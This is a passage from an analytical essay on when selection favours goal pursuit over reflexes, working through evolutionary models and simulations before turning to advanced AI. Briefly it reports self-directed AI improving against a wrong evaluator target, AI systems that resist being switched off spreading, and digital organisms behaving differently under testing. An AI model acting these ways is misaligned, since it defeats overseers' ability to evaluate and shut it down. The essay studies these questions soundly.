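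Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses by not having the best f. More exactly, it is the difference in the expected logarithm of growth per generation:

R = p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the probability of a wet year rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that still has f = 0.4 has a regret of 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) = 0.081. Its growth factor is typically e^−0.081 = 0.92 times that of the best lineage.

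Lo and Zhao compare three ways of catching up. Under Darwinian evolution, f never changes within a lineage, and the population improves only as a better lineage replaces a worse one. Under Lamarckian evolution, the worse lineage also learns, closing a fixed share of the distance to the best f in each generation. Under what they call agent-directed evolution, the worse lineage generates variants of its behaviour, an outside evaluator picks the one closest to the target, and learning continues from there. They simulated the change from 0.4 to 0.6, starting with one adapted individual in 10,000. The population's regret fell to 1% of its initial value after about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and 6 with agent-directed evolution using a single variant per generation. These figures assume that learning and search always move in the right direction.

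Now let the target be wrong. Wet years have a probability of 0.6, but the evaluator prefers whatever is closest to 0.8. Take the settings from their example, one variant per generation and 10% learning, and pretend that every random draw is average. The distance to the target then shrinks by about a third in each generation:

| Generation | f | Regret measured against the target (0.8) | True regret (0.6) |
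|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.335 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.159 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.077 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| In the long run | 0.80 | 0 | 0.105 |

For two generations, the lineage improves even though its target is wrong. It then passes the best behaviour and continues toward the target, ending up worse off than before it began to adapt, while its score with the evaluator improves throughout. Lo and Zhao prove that, in general, a lineage approaches a wrong target exactly as fast as it would a correct one, and that its true regret settles at the regret of the target, which is always above zero. More variants only get it there sooner. Lo and Zhao present this mainly as a warning about AI systems that direct their own improvement.

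A wrong target can be better than none. With a target of 0.5, true regret would fall from 0.081 to 0.020 and stay there, so the lineage would keep most of the benefit.

The population can still recover if it contains another lineage with the right behaviour, because selection depends on actual offspring, not on the evaluator. Regret also determines the speed of recovery, so selection is slowest to correct goals that are nearly right. With the target at 0.8, a correct lineage that makes up one in 10,000 would need roughly 88 generations to reach half the population, counting from when the misled lineage has settled. With the target at 0.5, it would need about 460. If there is no correct lineage, the population never recovers, because the model leaves out mutation and the target can't change.

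### When to inherit a goal and when to inherit the behaviour

In another invented example of the trade-off, a creature meets 20 kinds of fruit, each ten times in its life. Half the kinds are nourishing and add 1 to its score each time it eats one, and the other half are poisonous and subtract 1.

One type of creature inherits a fixed response to each of 20 kinds of fruit. If every response is right, it scores 100. It loses 10 for each wrong response, because it either misses a good fruit ten times or eats a bad one ten times. The other type inherits only a liking for sweetness. It tries every kind once and from then on eats only the sweet ones. If sweet always means nourishing, it gains 100 from the good fruit and loses 10 by trying the bad ones, for a total of 90. It loses another 9 for each kind that is sweet but bad, or good but not sweet.

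| | Score |
|---|---|
| Inherited responses, k of them wrong | 100 − 10k |
| Inherited liking for sweetness, misleading for j kinds | 90 − 9j |

If the inherited responses are perfect, a goal has no benefit, and the creature that has one wastes ten meals learning what its rival knows from birth. If one response is wrong and taste is reliable, both types score 90. If five are wrong, the creature with the goal scores 90 and its rival 50. But if sweetness also misleads the creature with the goal about five kinds of food, it scores 45, which is again less than its rival. So a goal helps when it is wrong about clearly fewer things than the behaviour it replaces.

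This is often likely, because a single taste can cover many kinds of fruit, including kinds that no ancestor ever met, while each fixed response must be inherited separately. That breadth also makes a bad goal more dangerous than a bad fixed response. A mutation that reverses the taste for sweetness makes the creature respond wrongly to all 20 kinds of fruit, for a score of −90, whereas a mutation in one fixed response affects only one kind.

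## How environmental change and unpredictability alter the payoff

In the fruit example, a goal was worth having if it was wrong in clearly fewer cases than the inherited responses it replaced. Inherited responses often go wrong because the environment has changed since they evolved, so the value of a goal depends partly on how fast the environment changes.

Suppose an inherited reflex is right with probability r, and a creature that pursues a goal succeeds with probability a. Success is worth b units of food, and deliberation uses c units of energy. The reflex earns r × b on average and goal pursuit earns a × b − c, so goal pursuit wins when

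(a − r) × b > c

With a = 0.9, b = 10 and c = 2, goal pursuit yields 7 and the reflex yields 10r, so the two are equal at r = 0.7. This threshold also depends on the value of success, and would fall to r = 0.4 if b were only 4.

Environmental change between generations lowers r, the share of generations in which the reflex is right. Suppose each change makes the reflex wrong, and selection takes 20 generations to replace it. If a change comes every N generations, r = 1 − 20/N, which is below 0.7 when N is less than about 67.

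Change within a lifetime can also lower a. Suppose there are two options, one good and one bad, and they swap every k choices. A reflex is right half the time. The goal-pursuing creature has to guess for the first five choices after each swap and then succeeds 90% of the time, so a = 0.9 − 2/k.

| Time between changes | r | a | Reflex earns | Goal pursuit earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 generations | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 7 |
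| 67 generations | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 generations | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 choices | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 choices | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 choices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |

In this example, goals are worth having only when the environment changes at an intermediate rate. When change is slow, selection keeps the reflex accurate. When it is very fast, the creature bases its deliberation on conditions that no longer exist.

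Some changes do not lower r. If the weather changes but the best food stays the same, the reflex works as well as before. A reflex can also respond to a sign of the change, such as a smell that appears only when one food turns bad. Environmental change therefore favours goal-directed action over reflexes only if it changes the best action in ways that no simple cue signals.

### How long to stick with a goal

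An agent that pursues goals must decide how often to reconsider them. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a program that simulates a robot in a world that changes while the robot thinks. *Introducing the Tileworld*, which describes the original program, hypothesized that the best way to ration reasoning depends largely on the environment.

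In the simplified version, an agent moves around a grid and scores by reaching holes, which appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent. Bold agents did better when change was slow, because cautious agents spent time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when change was fast, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

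A small calculation with invented numbers gives a similar pattern. Every hole is 10 steps away, and the agent's target has a fixed chance of disappearing in each unit of time. The bold agent walks all 10 steps even if the hole has disappeared. The cautious agent checks after every step, which takes a fifth of a step's time, and sets off for a new hole if its target has gone. A third agent, the alert one, notices a disappearance without stopping to check.

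| Chance that the hole disappears, per unit of time | Bold | Cautious | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

(The numbers are holes reached per 100 units of time.)

The cautious agent overtakes the bold one at a little over 5%, but by then both reach far fewer holes than before. In the break-even rule, fast change has lowered a, and checking more often recovers only part of the loss while raising c. The alert agent does best in every row. It has what amounts to a reflex that triggers rethinking, so reflexes can make goal pursuit more effective as well as compete with it.

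In Tileworld, the researchers set each agent's level of commitment by hand and no agents reproduced, so it is not an evolutionary simulation. All the agents also had goals. The experiments therefore show how change affects ways of pursuing goals, but they don't compare goal-directed agents with reflex agents.

### When a habit is as good as a plan

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compared planning with an alternative. Its simulated prey has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator that is on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey heads toward it 75% of the time and otherwise moves at random.

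The planning prey imagines up to 5,000 future states before each move, using an accurate model of how the predator behaves, but it can look only about six moves ahead, and safety is at least 14 moves away. The habitual prey picks a complete route from those on which the planner survived, favouring routes that have worked well. It then follows that route to the end, whatever the predator does.

The first experiment took place in open water, with prey that could see between one and five cells ahead. Planning helped more when the prey could see further. But survival did not differ significantly between the habitual prey and the best planner at any visual range. Nearly all successful routes followed the edges of the grid, so a prey that had learned such a route had little to gain from planning.

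Mugan and MacIver simulated land environments by adding obstacles, with ten levels of clutter and 20 random layouts at each level. Habit and planning again did about equally well when there was very little clutter or a lot of it. At medium levels, where open and closed areas lay side by side, prey that planned survived significantly more often than prey that relied on habit (p < 0.0001). In these layouts, prey could hide behind obstacles and choose among several routes, and the best choice depended on where the predator went.

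The same predator moved just as unpredictably in all these habitats. Planning had an advantage only where the predator's movements affected what the prey should do, which is the condition for a low r.

In another experiment, the researchers restricted the planning prey's sight to a few cells in the habitats with the greatest variety of successful routes. The prey survived much less often, because it lost track of the predator and planned around places where the predator might be. Its survival rate was then not significantly different from that of habitual prey with unrestricted sight (p = 0.28).

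Another simulated prey used a hybrid strategy, following habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planning when it entered or crossed well-connected ones. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned (p = 0.09). An animal might therefore get most of the benefit of planning while incurring much less than the full value of c.

Mugan and MacIver connect their results to the evolution of planning in animals that moved onto land, but their simulation contains no evolution. The prey doesn't reproduce, and planning uses none of its energy or time. The habitual prey is also a weak comparison because it ignores the predator once it has chosen a route. Prey with a simple reflex, such as keeping an obstacle between itself and the predator, might have survived much more often in the cluttered habitats. Planning would therefore probably have a smaller advantage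 over a good reflex than it has over habit here.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planning can fail to help even in a task that psychologists designed to detect it. In the first of the task's two stages, a person picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to one second-stage state and sometimes to the other. The person then makes another choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift slowly over time. Someone who acts from habit tends to repeat a first choice that led to a reward, while a planner also considers whether that choice usually leads to the state where the reward came.

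Kool and colleagues simulated agents that relied on planning to different degrees, and those that planned more did not earn more. To see why, suppose, using invented but typical numbers, that the best option in one second-stage state is rewarding 60% of the time, the best in the other 50%, and each first choice leads to its usual state 70% of the time. A perfect first choice then brings a reward with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, compared with 0.55 for a coin toss. The perfect choice adds only 0.02 rewards per trial, and a planner would gain even less because its estimates of the drifting chances are imperfect.

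The researchers then redesigned the task so that each first choice always led to the same place, and the rewards differed more and changed faster. Simulated agents that planned more now earned more, and human participants also relied more on planning than in the original task. These experiments involve no evolution either.

### Copying in a changing world

Environmental change affects the copier differently from the reflex creature, because the copier's information is only as old as the behaviour it imitates. The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) modelled this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, using a population in which some individuals learn for themselves and others copy.

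The numbers from the break-even rule can illustrate his argument. Goal-pursuing creatures work out what to do and earn 7. Each copier imitates a random member of the previous generation without deliberating, and earns 10 if the behaviour works. Each generation has a 10% chance that the world changes and all old behaviour stops working.

A lone copier imitates a behaviour that worked with probability 0.9 and still works with probability 0.9, so it earns 8.1 and copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may be several changes out of date. If L is the share of goal-pursuing creatures and u the chance of a change, the probability q that a copier gets it right settles on average at

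q = (1 − u) × [0.9L + q(1 − L)]

Copying stops spreading when copiers also earn 7, which means q = 0.7. With u = 0.1, this happens when 61% of the population are copiers. Selection favours copying up to that point, but everyone then earns 7 on average, the same as before there were any copiers. This result is called Rogers's paradox.

Copying becomes less common as the environment changes faster. Copiers reach 82% of the population when the rate of change, u, is 0.05, but only 12.5% when u is 0.2. Above about 0.22, even a lone copier earns less than 7, so copying can't spread. The average payoff at the end is 7 in every case.

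The paradox depends on copiers that imitate blindly. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, consider individuals that copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. In the example with u = 0.1, a population of such creatures would earn about 9.7 each if they recognised failures at once and lost nothing by them. They seldom have to deliberate, and they correct outdated behaviour before others copy it. To recognise a failure, a creature needs some way to judge whether a result is good, like the inherited evaluations of Ackley and Littman's agents.

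*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) tested copying on a much larger scale, in a tournament of 104 strategies. The strategies controlled agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. Each round, an agent could try a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. Agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

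This evolutionary simulation included the kind of test described earlier for seekers and reflex creatures. In the first stage, the organisers let one strategy establish itself in a population of 100, then introduced a second by mutation. They did this for each pair of strategies in both orders.

Strategies that relied heavily on observation did very well, and the winner learned almost entirely by copying. Copying worked because agents mostly performed the best behaviour they knew. If an agent knows three behaviours with payoffs of 2, 5 and 9, an observer will usually see the one worth 9, whereas an agent that tries something new may get any of the 100 behaviours. Copying errors also introduced new behaviours, so a population of copiers could still make discoveries.

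Copied information went out of date sooner when the environment changed faster, but copying still worked better than trial and error unless change was extremely fast. This differs from Rogers's result mainly because the demonstrators reacted to change. When a behaviour stopped being rewarded, they switched to another, and observers saw the new behaviour instead.

The winning strategy, called *discountmachine*, gave less weight to older information and took into account how fast the environment was changing. It copied to increase its payoff and estimated whether further learning was worthwhile. Although it learned by copying, its decisions look more like those of the seeker than those of the copier in the field, which moves the way others are moving. The tournament is evidence that selection can favour copying over individual discovery, but the winner still chose by expected payoff, so the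 result is not evidence against agents that do so.

### Neuromodulated agents at the river

In the river-crossing study, an agent's environment changed whenever its partner moved a Stone. In later experiments in her thesis, Barnes gave agents a way to switch between behaviours and tested them in increasingly variable environments. The method is called neuromodulation, after the chemical signals that regulate activity in animal brains.

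Her new agents have 18 hidden neurons in three layers, instead of four in a single layer. In the plastic agents, mutation can switch any hidden neuron between ordinary and modulatory. Both types pass on positive signals in the same way, but only ordinary neurons pass on a signal when the incoming sum is negative.

Suppose a neuron adds 1 if the agent is carrying a Stone and subtracts 0.5 if it is standing on Grass. On Grass, the sum is 0.5 with a Stone and −0.5 without one. When the agent had no Stone, an ordinary neuron would send a negative signal through all its connections, which might weaken the agent's attraction to Resources. A modulatory neuron would output zero instead. It can therefore change the agent's response to Water while the agent carries a Stone, without affecting its behavior the rest of the time.

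Barnes calls this ability behavioural plasticity, though it doesn't involve learning. Like the earlier agents, a plastic agent always responds to the same inputs with the same sub-goals, so it couldn't change its behaviour if a familiar situation began to call for a different response. Plasticity in this sense can raise r, but it doesn't make reflexive behaviour goal-directed.

Each experiment had 100 runs of 500,000 generations with plastic agents and another 100 with ordinary ones. Barnes varied the setting in two ways:

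- The partner either evolved alongside the agent (coevolved) or was a different random agent in every generation.
- Agents faced one environment per generation, shared with a partner; or two, the first alone and the second shared; or four, alternating between alone and shared.

An agent's fitness is the sum of its scores, so the best possible totals are 1.0, 1.7 and 3.4. The table also includes a solitary experiment. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary agents and the second for plastic ones.

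| Setting | Runs that ended with the goal achieved everywhere | Mean fitness at the end | Median generations with the goal achieved everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37, 77 | 0.57, 0.65 | 170, 412,955 |
| One environment, coevolved partner | 68, 94 | 0.75, 0.84 | 258,916, 436,195 |
| One environment, random partners | 60, 86 | 0.77, 0.86 | 298,262, 404,514 |
| Two environments, coevolved partner | 37, 66 | 1.29, 1.42 | 6, 323,905 |
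| Two environments, random partners | 28, 67 | 1.31, 1.50 | 2, 371,087 |
| Four environments, coevolved partners | 26, 66 | 2.53, 2.82 | 0, 311,899 |
| Four environments, random partners | 27, 79 | 2.71, 3.05 | 0, 327,471 |

Plastic agents did better in every setting. The gap is widest in the last column when agents also have to succeed alone. In that case, at least half of the ordinary populations almost never achieved the goal everywhere, while the typical plastic population did so for most of its run. Plastic agents also coped better with a sudden change. When Barnes evolved agents alone for 500,000 generations and then with a partner for another 500,000, 99 of the plastic populations ended up achieving the goal, compared with 73 of the ordinary ones.

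She concludes that plasticity helps more as the environment becomes more variable. In the experiments with partners, its effect on fitness does grow, from an effect size (r, as used earlier for volatility) of 0.24 with one environment and a coevolved partner to 0.67 with four environments and random partners. But the effect was also large, at 0.55, for solitary agents, whose environment varied least. Part of the increase may therefore come from the solitary tests in the two- and four-environment settings, where an agent can't rely on a partner's bridge. Plasticity raised the share of successful runs by 52 percentage points in the most variable setting and by 40 in the solitary one, which gives some support to her conclusion.

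The mean fitness figures for random partners in two or four environments may be unreliable because they are higher than Barnes's own breakdown of final scores allows. For ordinary agents in two environments, the breakdown gives at most 1.18, not 1.31. Plastic agents still do better in the breakdown, with up to 1.40.

### Why plasticity helped

The danger of drowning explains little of the task's difficulty. Barnes built a protected version in which agents can't enter the river, so they don't need to evolve an aversion to it. Of the 100 ordinary populations, 40 solved this version alone, barely more than the 37 that solved the lethal one. Plasticity raised the figure to 85. Both versions lowered an agent's score for a half-finished bridge, which may have been the greater obstacle.

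Plasticity may have helped evolution explore as well as directly improving agents' behaviour. Each newborn plastic agent has a 15% chance of a mutation that changes the type of one hidden neuron, and ordinary agents have no such mutation. In the earlier study, adding random immigrants brought all 100 solitary populations to the goal, even though their networks were much smaller and had no plasticity. A fairer comparison would give plastic and ordinary populations the same amount of behavioural variation.

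The evolved networks also give little sign that selection favoured having more modulatory neurons. If 18 neurons switched type at random for long enough, about nine would be modulatory, and the most common arrangements in Barnes's first set of experiments had between 7 and 11. She notes that no agent had fewer than three, but chance alone would produce only about one such agent in 1,500. Selection may still have favoured modulatory neurons in particular positions, since this count doesn't show what each neuron did. Removing them one at a time would show which ones an agent needed.

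Barnes also found that, among plastic agents in one shared environment, no population shared the work with a coevolved partner at the end, while 59 of 100 did with a random one. She suggests that varied partners favour agents that can build alone and still benefit from help. But the random partner in each generation, including the last, was the same for all 100 runs. With four environments, 68 plastic populations shared the work with one of the two final partners and only 23 with the other. The number that appeared to cooperate therefore seems to have depended heavily on which partner they met last. Averages over many partners would be much better evidence.

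### Does plasticity make evolution more volatile?

According to the abstract of Barnes's thesis, plastic agents in highly variable environments achieve their goals more often and with less volatility. The full title of a related paper, *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments But at the Cost of Volatility*, appears to contradict the claim about volatility. That paper underlies her first set of experiments, where partners coevolved. The claim of lower volatility comes from the second set, which added random partners. The mean values follow, again with ordinary agents first.

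| Setting | Standard deviation | Cumulative change | Count of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, coevolved | 0.080, 0.098 | 41, 97 | 174, 373 |
| Two environments, coevolved | 0.067, 0.109 | 42, 201 | 167, 892 |
| Four environments, coevolved | 0.130, 0.203 | 87, 442 | 322, 1,850 |
| One environment, random | 0.213, 0.176 | 12,000, 9,130 | 29,400, 30,400 |
| Two environments, random | 0.207, 0.180 | 11,400, 8,220 | 29,300, 30,900 |
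| Four environments, random | 0.227, 0.280 | 11,700, 9,940 | 32,300, 41,700 |

With coevolved partners, plastic agents are more volatile on all three measures. With random partners, their fitness changes more often, but the changes add up to less. The standard deviation of their fitness is lower in one or two environments and higher in four. The title's claim therefore holds for coevolved partners, and the abstract's claim holds for the total amount of change with random partners. In the most variable setting, only one of the three measures is lower for plastic agents.

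Both results have the same explanation. A coevolved partner may behave the same way for thousands of generations, so a population that never learns to cross can stay at 0.5 with hardly any volatility. Plastic populations fail less often, so they show more changes. With random partners, no population can settle like this. A population that can't build a bridge drops from 1.0 to 0.5 whenever its partner doesn't build one, while a population that can build one drops only to 0.7.

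The average size of a change fits this explanation. In one environment with random partners, it is 12,000/29,400 = 0.41 for ordinary agents and 9,130/30,400 = 0.30 for plastic ones. Plasticity seems to have made evolution steadier by limiting agents' losses when a partner let them down, but only where this happened often.

### When a steady lineage wins

Selection favours low volatility only if it leads to more descendants. Suppose members of one lineage each have 4 surviving offspring in good generations and 1 in bad ones, with good and bad generations alternating, for an average of 2.5. Members of a second lineage average 2.2 in every generation. Over two generations, the first lineage grows by a factor of 4 × 1 = 4 and the second by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84. After ten generations, a single founder has 1,024 descendants in the first lineage and about 2,656 in the second.

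Growth multiplies from generation to generation, so the relevant average is the geometric mean,

G = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)

where w₁ to w_T are the average numbers of offspring in successive generations. It is 2 for the first lineage and 2.2 for the second. If fluctuations are not too large, G is roughly the ordinary mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean, so a lineage loses growth by fluctuating. Biologists call it bet-hedging when a lineage gives up some average success for steadier success.

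A steady lineage doesn't always outgrow a fluctuating one. If the first lineage alternated between 6 and 1, its geometric mean would be 2.45 and it would outgrow the steady one. For steadiness to be an advantage, the fluctuations also have to affect the whole lineage at once. If each member's luck is independent of its relatives', a large lineage grows at close to its ordinary average, because the lucky members make up for the unlucky ones.

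The river provides an example. By average score, exploitation (1.0 or 0.5) was better than building alone (0.7) once the partner built in more than 40% of generations. Suppose instead that offspring were proportional to score and that all the exploiters in a population met the same partner in each generation. Exploitation would then be better only if

1.0^q × 0.5^(1 − q) > 0.7

where q is the share of generations in which the partner builds. This requires q to be above about 49%, so selection for long-term growth would make dependence on an unreliable partner somewhat less attractive.

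The river-crossing experiments don't test this. If a partner stops building and every exploiter drops from 1.0 to 0.5, the program still removes one agent in each tournament, and the population leaves as many offspring as before. The drop hurts exploiters only if builders in the same population can replace them. Because the types of population never compete, lower volatility gives no type an advantage.

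Where types do compete and offspring numbers fluctuate, the geometric mean can shift the break-even point towards goals. When the world changes, an inherited reflex fails in every creature that has it, while goal-pursuing creatures that make independent mistakes don't all fail together. Suppose every creature gets 10 units of food whatever it does, and its offspring are proportional to its total. Goal pursuit then brings 17 on average in every generation. The reflex brings 20 in generations when it is right and 10 when it is wrong. By ordinary averages the two break even at r = 0.7, as before, but in long-term growth they break even when

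20^r × 10^(1 − r) = 17

which gives r = 0.77. A reflex that is right in 75% of generations would thus earn more on average and still lose to goal pursuit in the long run.

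## What these models can and cannot say about the goals of advanced AI

In the calculations above, pursuing a goal beats an inherited reflex when the reflex is wrong often enough. Simulations this small can't support the conclusion that training will favour goals in AI systems too, even though those systems also meet situations that their training did not prepare them for. A river-crossing agent differs from a large trained AI system, such as a language model, in at least five ways, and each rules out a different inference from one to the other.

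| River-crossing agent | Large trained AI system | Inference that the difference blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 36 weights and at most 16 situations | Billions of weights and far more situations than it could store answers to | Small agents manage with fixed responses, so large systems will too |
| The design includes outputs for sub-goals | Usually no part designed to hold goals | The agents act through sub-goals, so sub-goals arise by themselves |
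| One task on one map | Many tasks, some of them new | An agent that scores well will pursue the same goal elsewhere |
| Random mutation | Gradient training, often starting from human text | Behaviour that rarely evolves is also hard to train |
| A fixed score | Developers and users who change what they reward | Selection will go on pushing in the same direction |

An agent that faces only 16 possible situations gains little from having a goal, because a table of 16 responses works as well. In the fruit example, a single liking for sweetness replaced 20 separate responses, and it would replace more if there were more kinds of fruit. A large AI system might therefore gain more from having goals than a small agent does. The river experiments provide no evidence for or against this.

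The difference in search method is also large. Mutation changes the weights at random, whereas gradient training calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each weight and moves all the weights in the direction that improves it:

new weight = old weight + step size × (change in score per unit change in the weight)

For small steps, a random change to n weights typically makes about 1/√n as much progress as a gradient step of the same size, and half the time it lowers the agent's score. That fraction is 1/6 for 36 weights and about 1/32,000 for a billion. So although 77 of the 100 solitary goal-rational populations failed to cross the river, gradient training might succeed much more often. It might also get stuck in the same place, because an agent's score falls when it puts its first Stone in the river, whatever method produced the agent.

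Gradient training usually adjusts a single network, so it has no rival type to compete with. Systems compete when people choose between them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives some examples: a training loop carries the successful copies of a model into the next round, a customer gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. Unlike the program that ran the river tournaments, the people choosing can change their minds about what they want.

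### Goals can evolve, but how often do they?

Evolution can produce agents that pursue goals, since it produced human beings. Simulations show that selection can also favour such agents over others. In the copying tournament, for instance, the winning strategy chose its actions by their expected payoff.

Showing that selection usually favours goals is much harder. All 100 solitary populations in the random condition crossed the river, so we can be 95% confident that populations fail less than about 3% of the time in that set-up. But those runs all took place at one river, and a claim about what usually happens across environments requires a sample of environments. Existing simulations are a biased sample because researchers tend to build worlds where the ability they study is useful. Watson's agents, for example, evolved memory in a world that required it.

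Such a frequency would apply to AI only if the sample also resembled the ways people train AI systems. Nobody has run such a study. Some researchers have instead looked for arguments that would hold in any environment of a certain kind.

### Does selection against waste produce goals?

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* begins by asking what kind of thing a goal is. Theorists often represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possibility, but they disagree about what the possibilities are. Coherence theorems use the outcomes of bets, AI researchers often use states of the world or whole histories, and people seem to care about things in their own mental models. A selection theorem would show which kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or a market produces across a broad class of environments. *Selection Theorems* proposes a research programme, so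 how much it can tell us about AI depends on which theorems researchers can prove.

Coherence arguments are the best-known candidates. They are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6, more than its original offer, for less access to the gym.

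Rohin Shah objects, in Grace's reconstruction, that any behaviour is coherent under some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Knowing that an agent is coherent therefore doesn't tell us that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but she thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely, because an agent's actual preferences matter. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to do something else. An agent with conflicting preferences likewise has a reason to revise them, its designers have a reason to revise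 the agent, and more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

Grace expects these revisions to be small. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about 12, and is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. Once it settles on a rate, it wastes less and gets more of what it wanted. This is why she thinks pressure towards coherence is usually also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

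An invasion experiment could test the part of her argument about competition by putting one agent with a consistent price into a population of agents without one. The result would depend on how much the other agents waste, because a 1% advantage barely helps a mutant in a population of 25.

Grace's argument also assumes an agent that already has preferences. She acknowledges that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that only tends to behave in certain ways, like the creature with two smell sensors. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly predicts some pressure towards goals only in systems that are already at least slightly goal-directed. The argument may therefore explain how weak goals become stronger, but not how a reflex becomes a goal. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and points out that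 humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page includes a post by Dan H and Elliott Thornley titled "There are no coherence theorems". One weakness in the usual coherence argument is that an agent can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. Suppose an agent can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and still can't decide when $10 is added to either trip. No single utility function fits these preferences, because if the trips had equal value, the agent would choose the one with the extra $10.

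Such an agent could lose money by swapping Paris plus $10 for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without the $10. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, so it would refuse the second swap. Selection against waste would then not remove this agent, even though it doesn't maximise a single utility function. Following this rule requires a memory, which the river-crossing agents lack.

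A simpler reason to expect goal-directed AI is that people want help with their own goals. But a person can hold the long-term goal while the AI system does only a small part of the work. For example, an accountant might tell a system each morning which invoices to check, and the system would never need to plan beyond that afternoon. An evolved agent in a simulation has no person to hold the long-term goal for it. Developers may still prefer systems that plan for months, since constant instructions slow the work down, but that would be a design choice rather than a consequence of coherence.

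### What a capable agent has to know

The seeker in the field needs to predict where its moves will take it. Similarly, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. By this they mean an approximation of the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and an action. The definition matters because people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and other kinds of model, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

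Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe it fully. Its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent receives a goal, which can combine alternatives and sequences of up to n sub-goals.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices then determine a world model whose error for each transition is at most

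√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability of the transition. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals in a row, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001.

The proof recovers these probabilities by making the agent choose between two goals. In a simplified example, a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in ten presses, or more than k times, and must choose before the first press. A good agent picks whichever is more likely. If it chooses "more than 2" when k is 2, but "at most 3" when k is 3, the door must open about 30% of the time. More presses give a more precise estimate.

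Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The world model they recovered from the agents became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This happened even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated an assumption of the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe, and to less general agents.

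This is the most rigorous of the arguments, but it assumes that the agent can already pursue whatever goal it receives. It therefore shows what goal pursuit requires, but not whether selection produces it or what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent's choices can contain all the information in a world model without the agent using that information to plan.

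Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Their theorem doesn't apply to agents with only one task either, such as the agents at the river. They suggest that world models may have evolved in animals that had to succeed at tasks on the first attempt because failure could kill them. For the theorem to apply, those animals would have had to succeed this way at many different tasks, since an animal with a few familiar tasks could get by with reflexes.

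### Wild selection or domestication?

Brennan and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, among others, for the view that alignment depends on the environments in which people train, deploy and select AI systems. The Darwinian version of this view has three premises: AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. If all three hold, the kinds best at getting themselves copied will become common, whether or not this is good for people. For instance, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

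The premises are plausible, since developers build new models from old ones and users abandon models that serve them badly. But the conclusion is about which systems spread, and a system can spread without having goals. Some old banking software has survived for decades without having that as a goal, because replacing it would be too disruptive. Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when they received the inputs of his test environment, are a simulated example.

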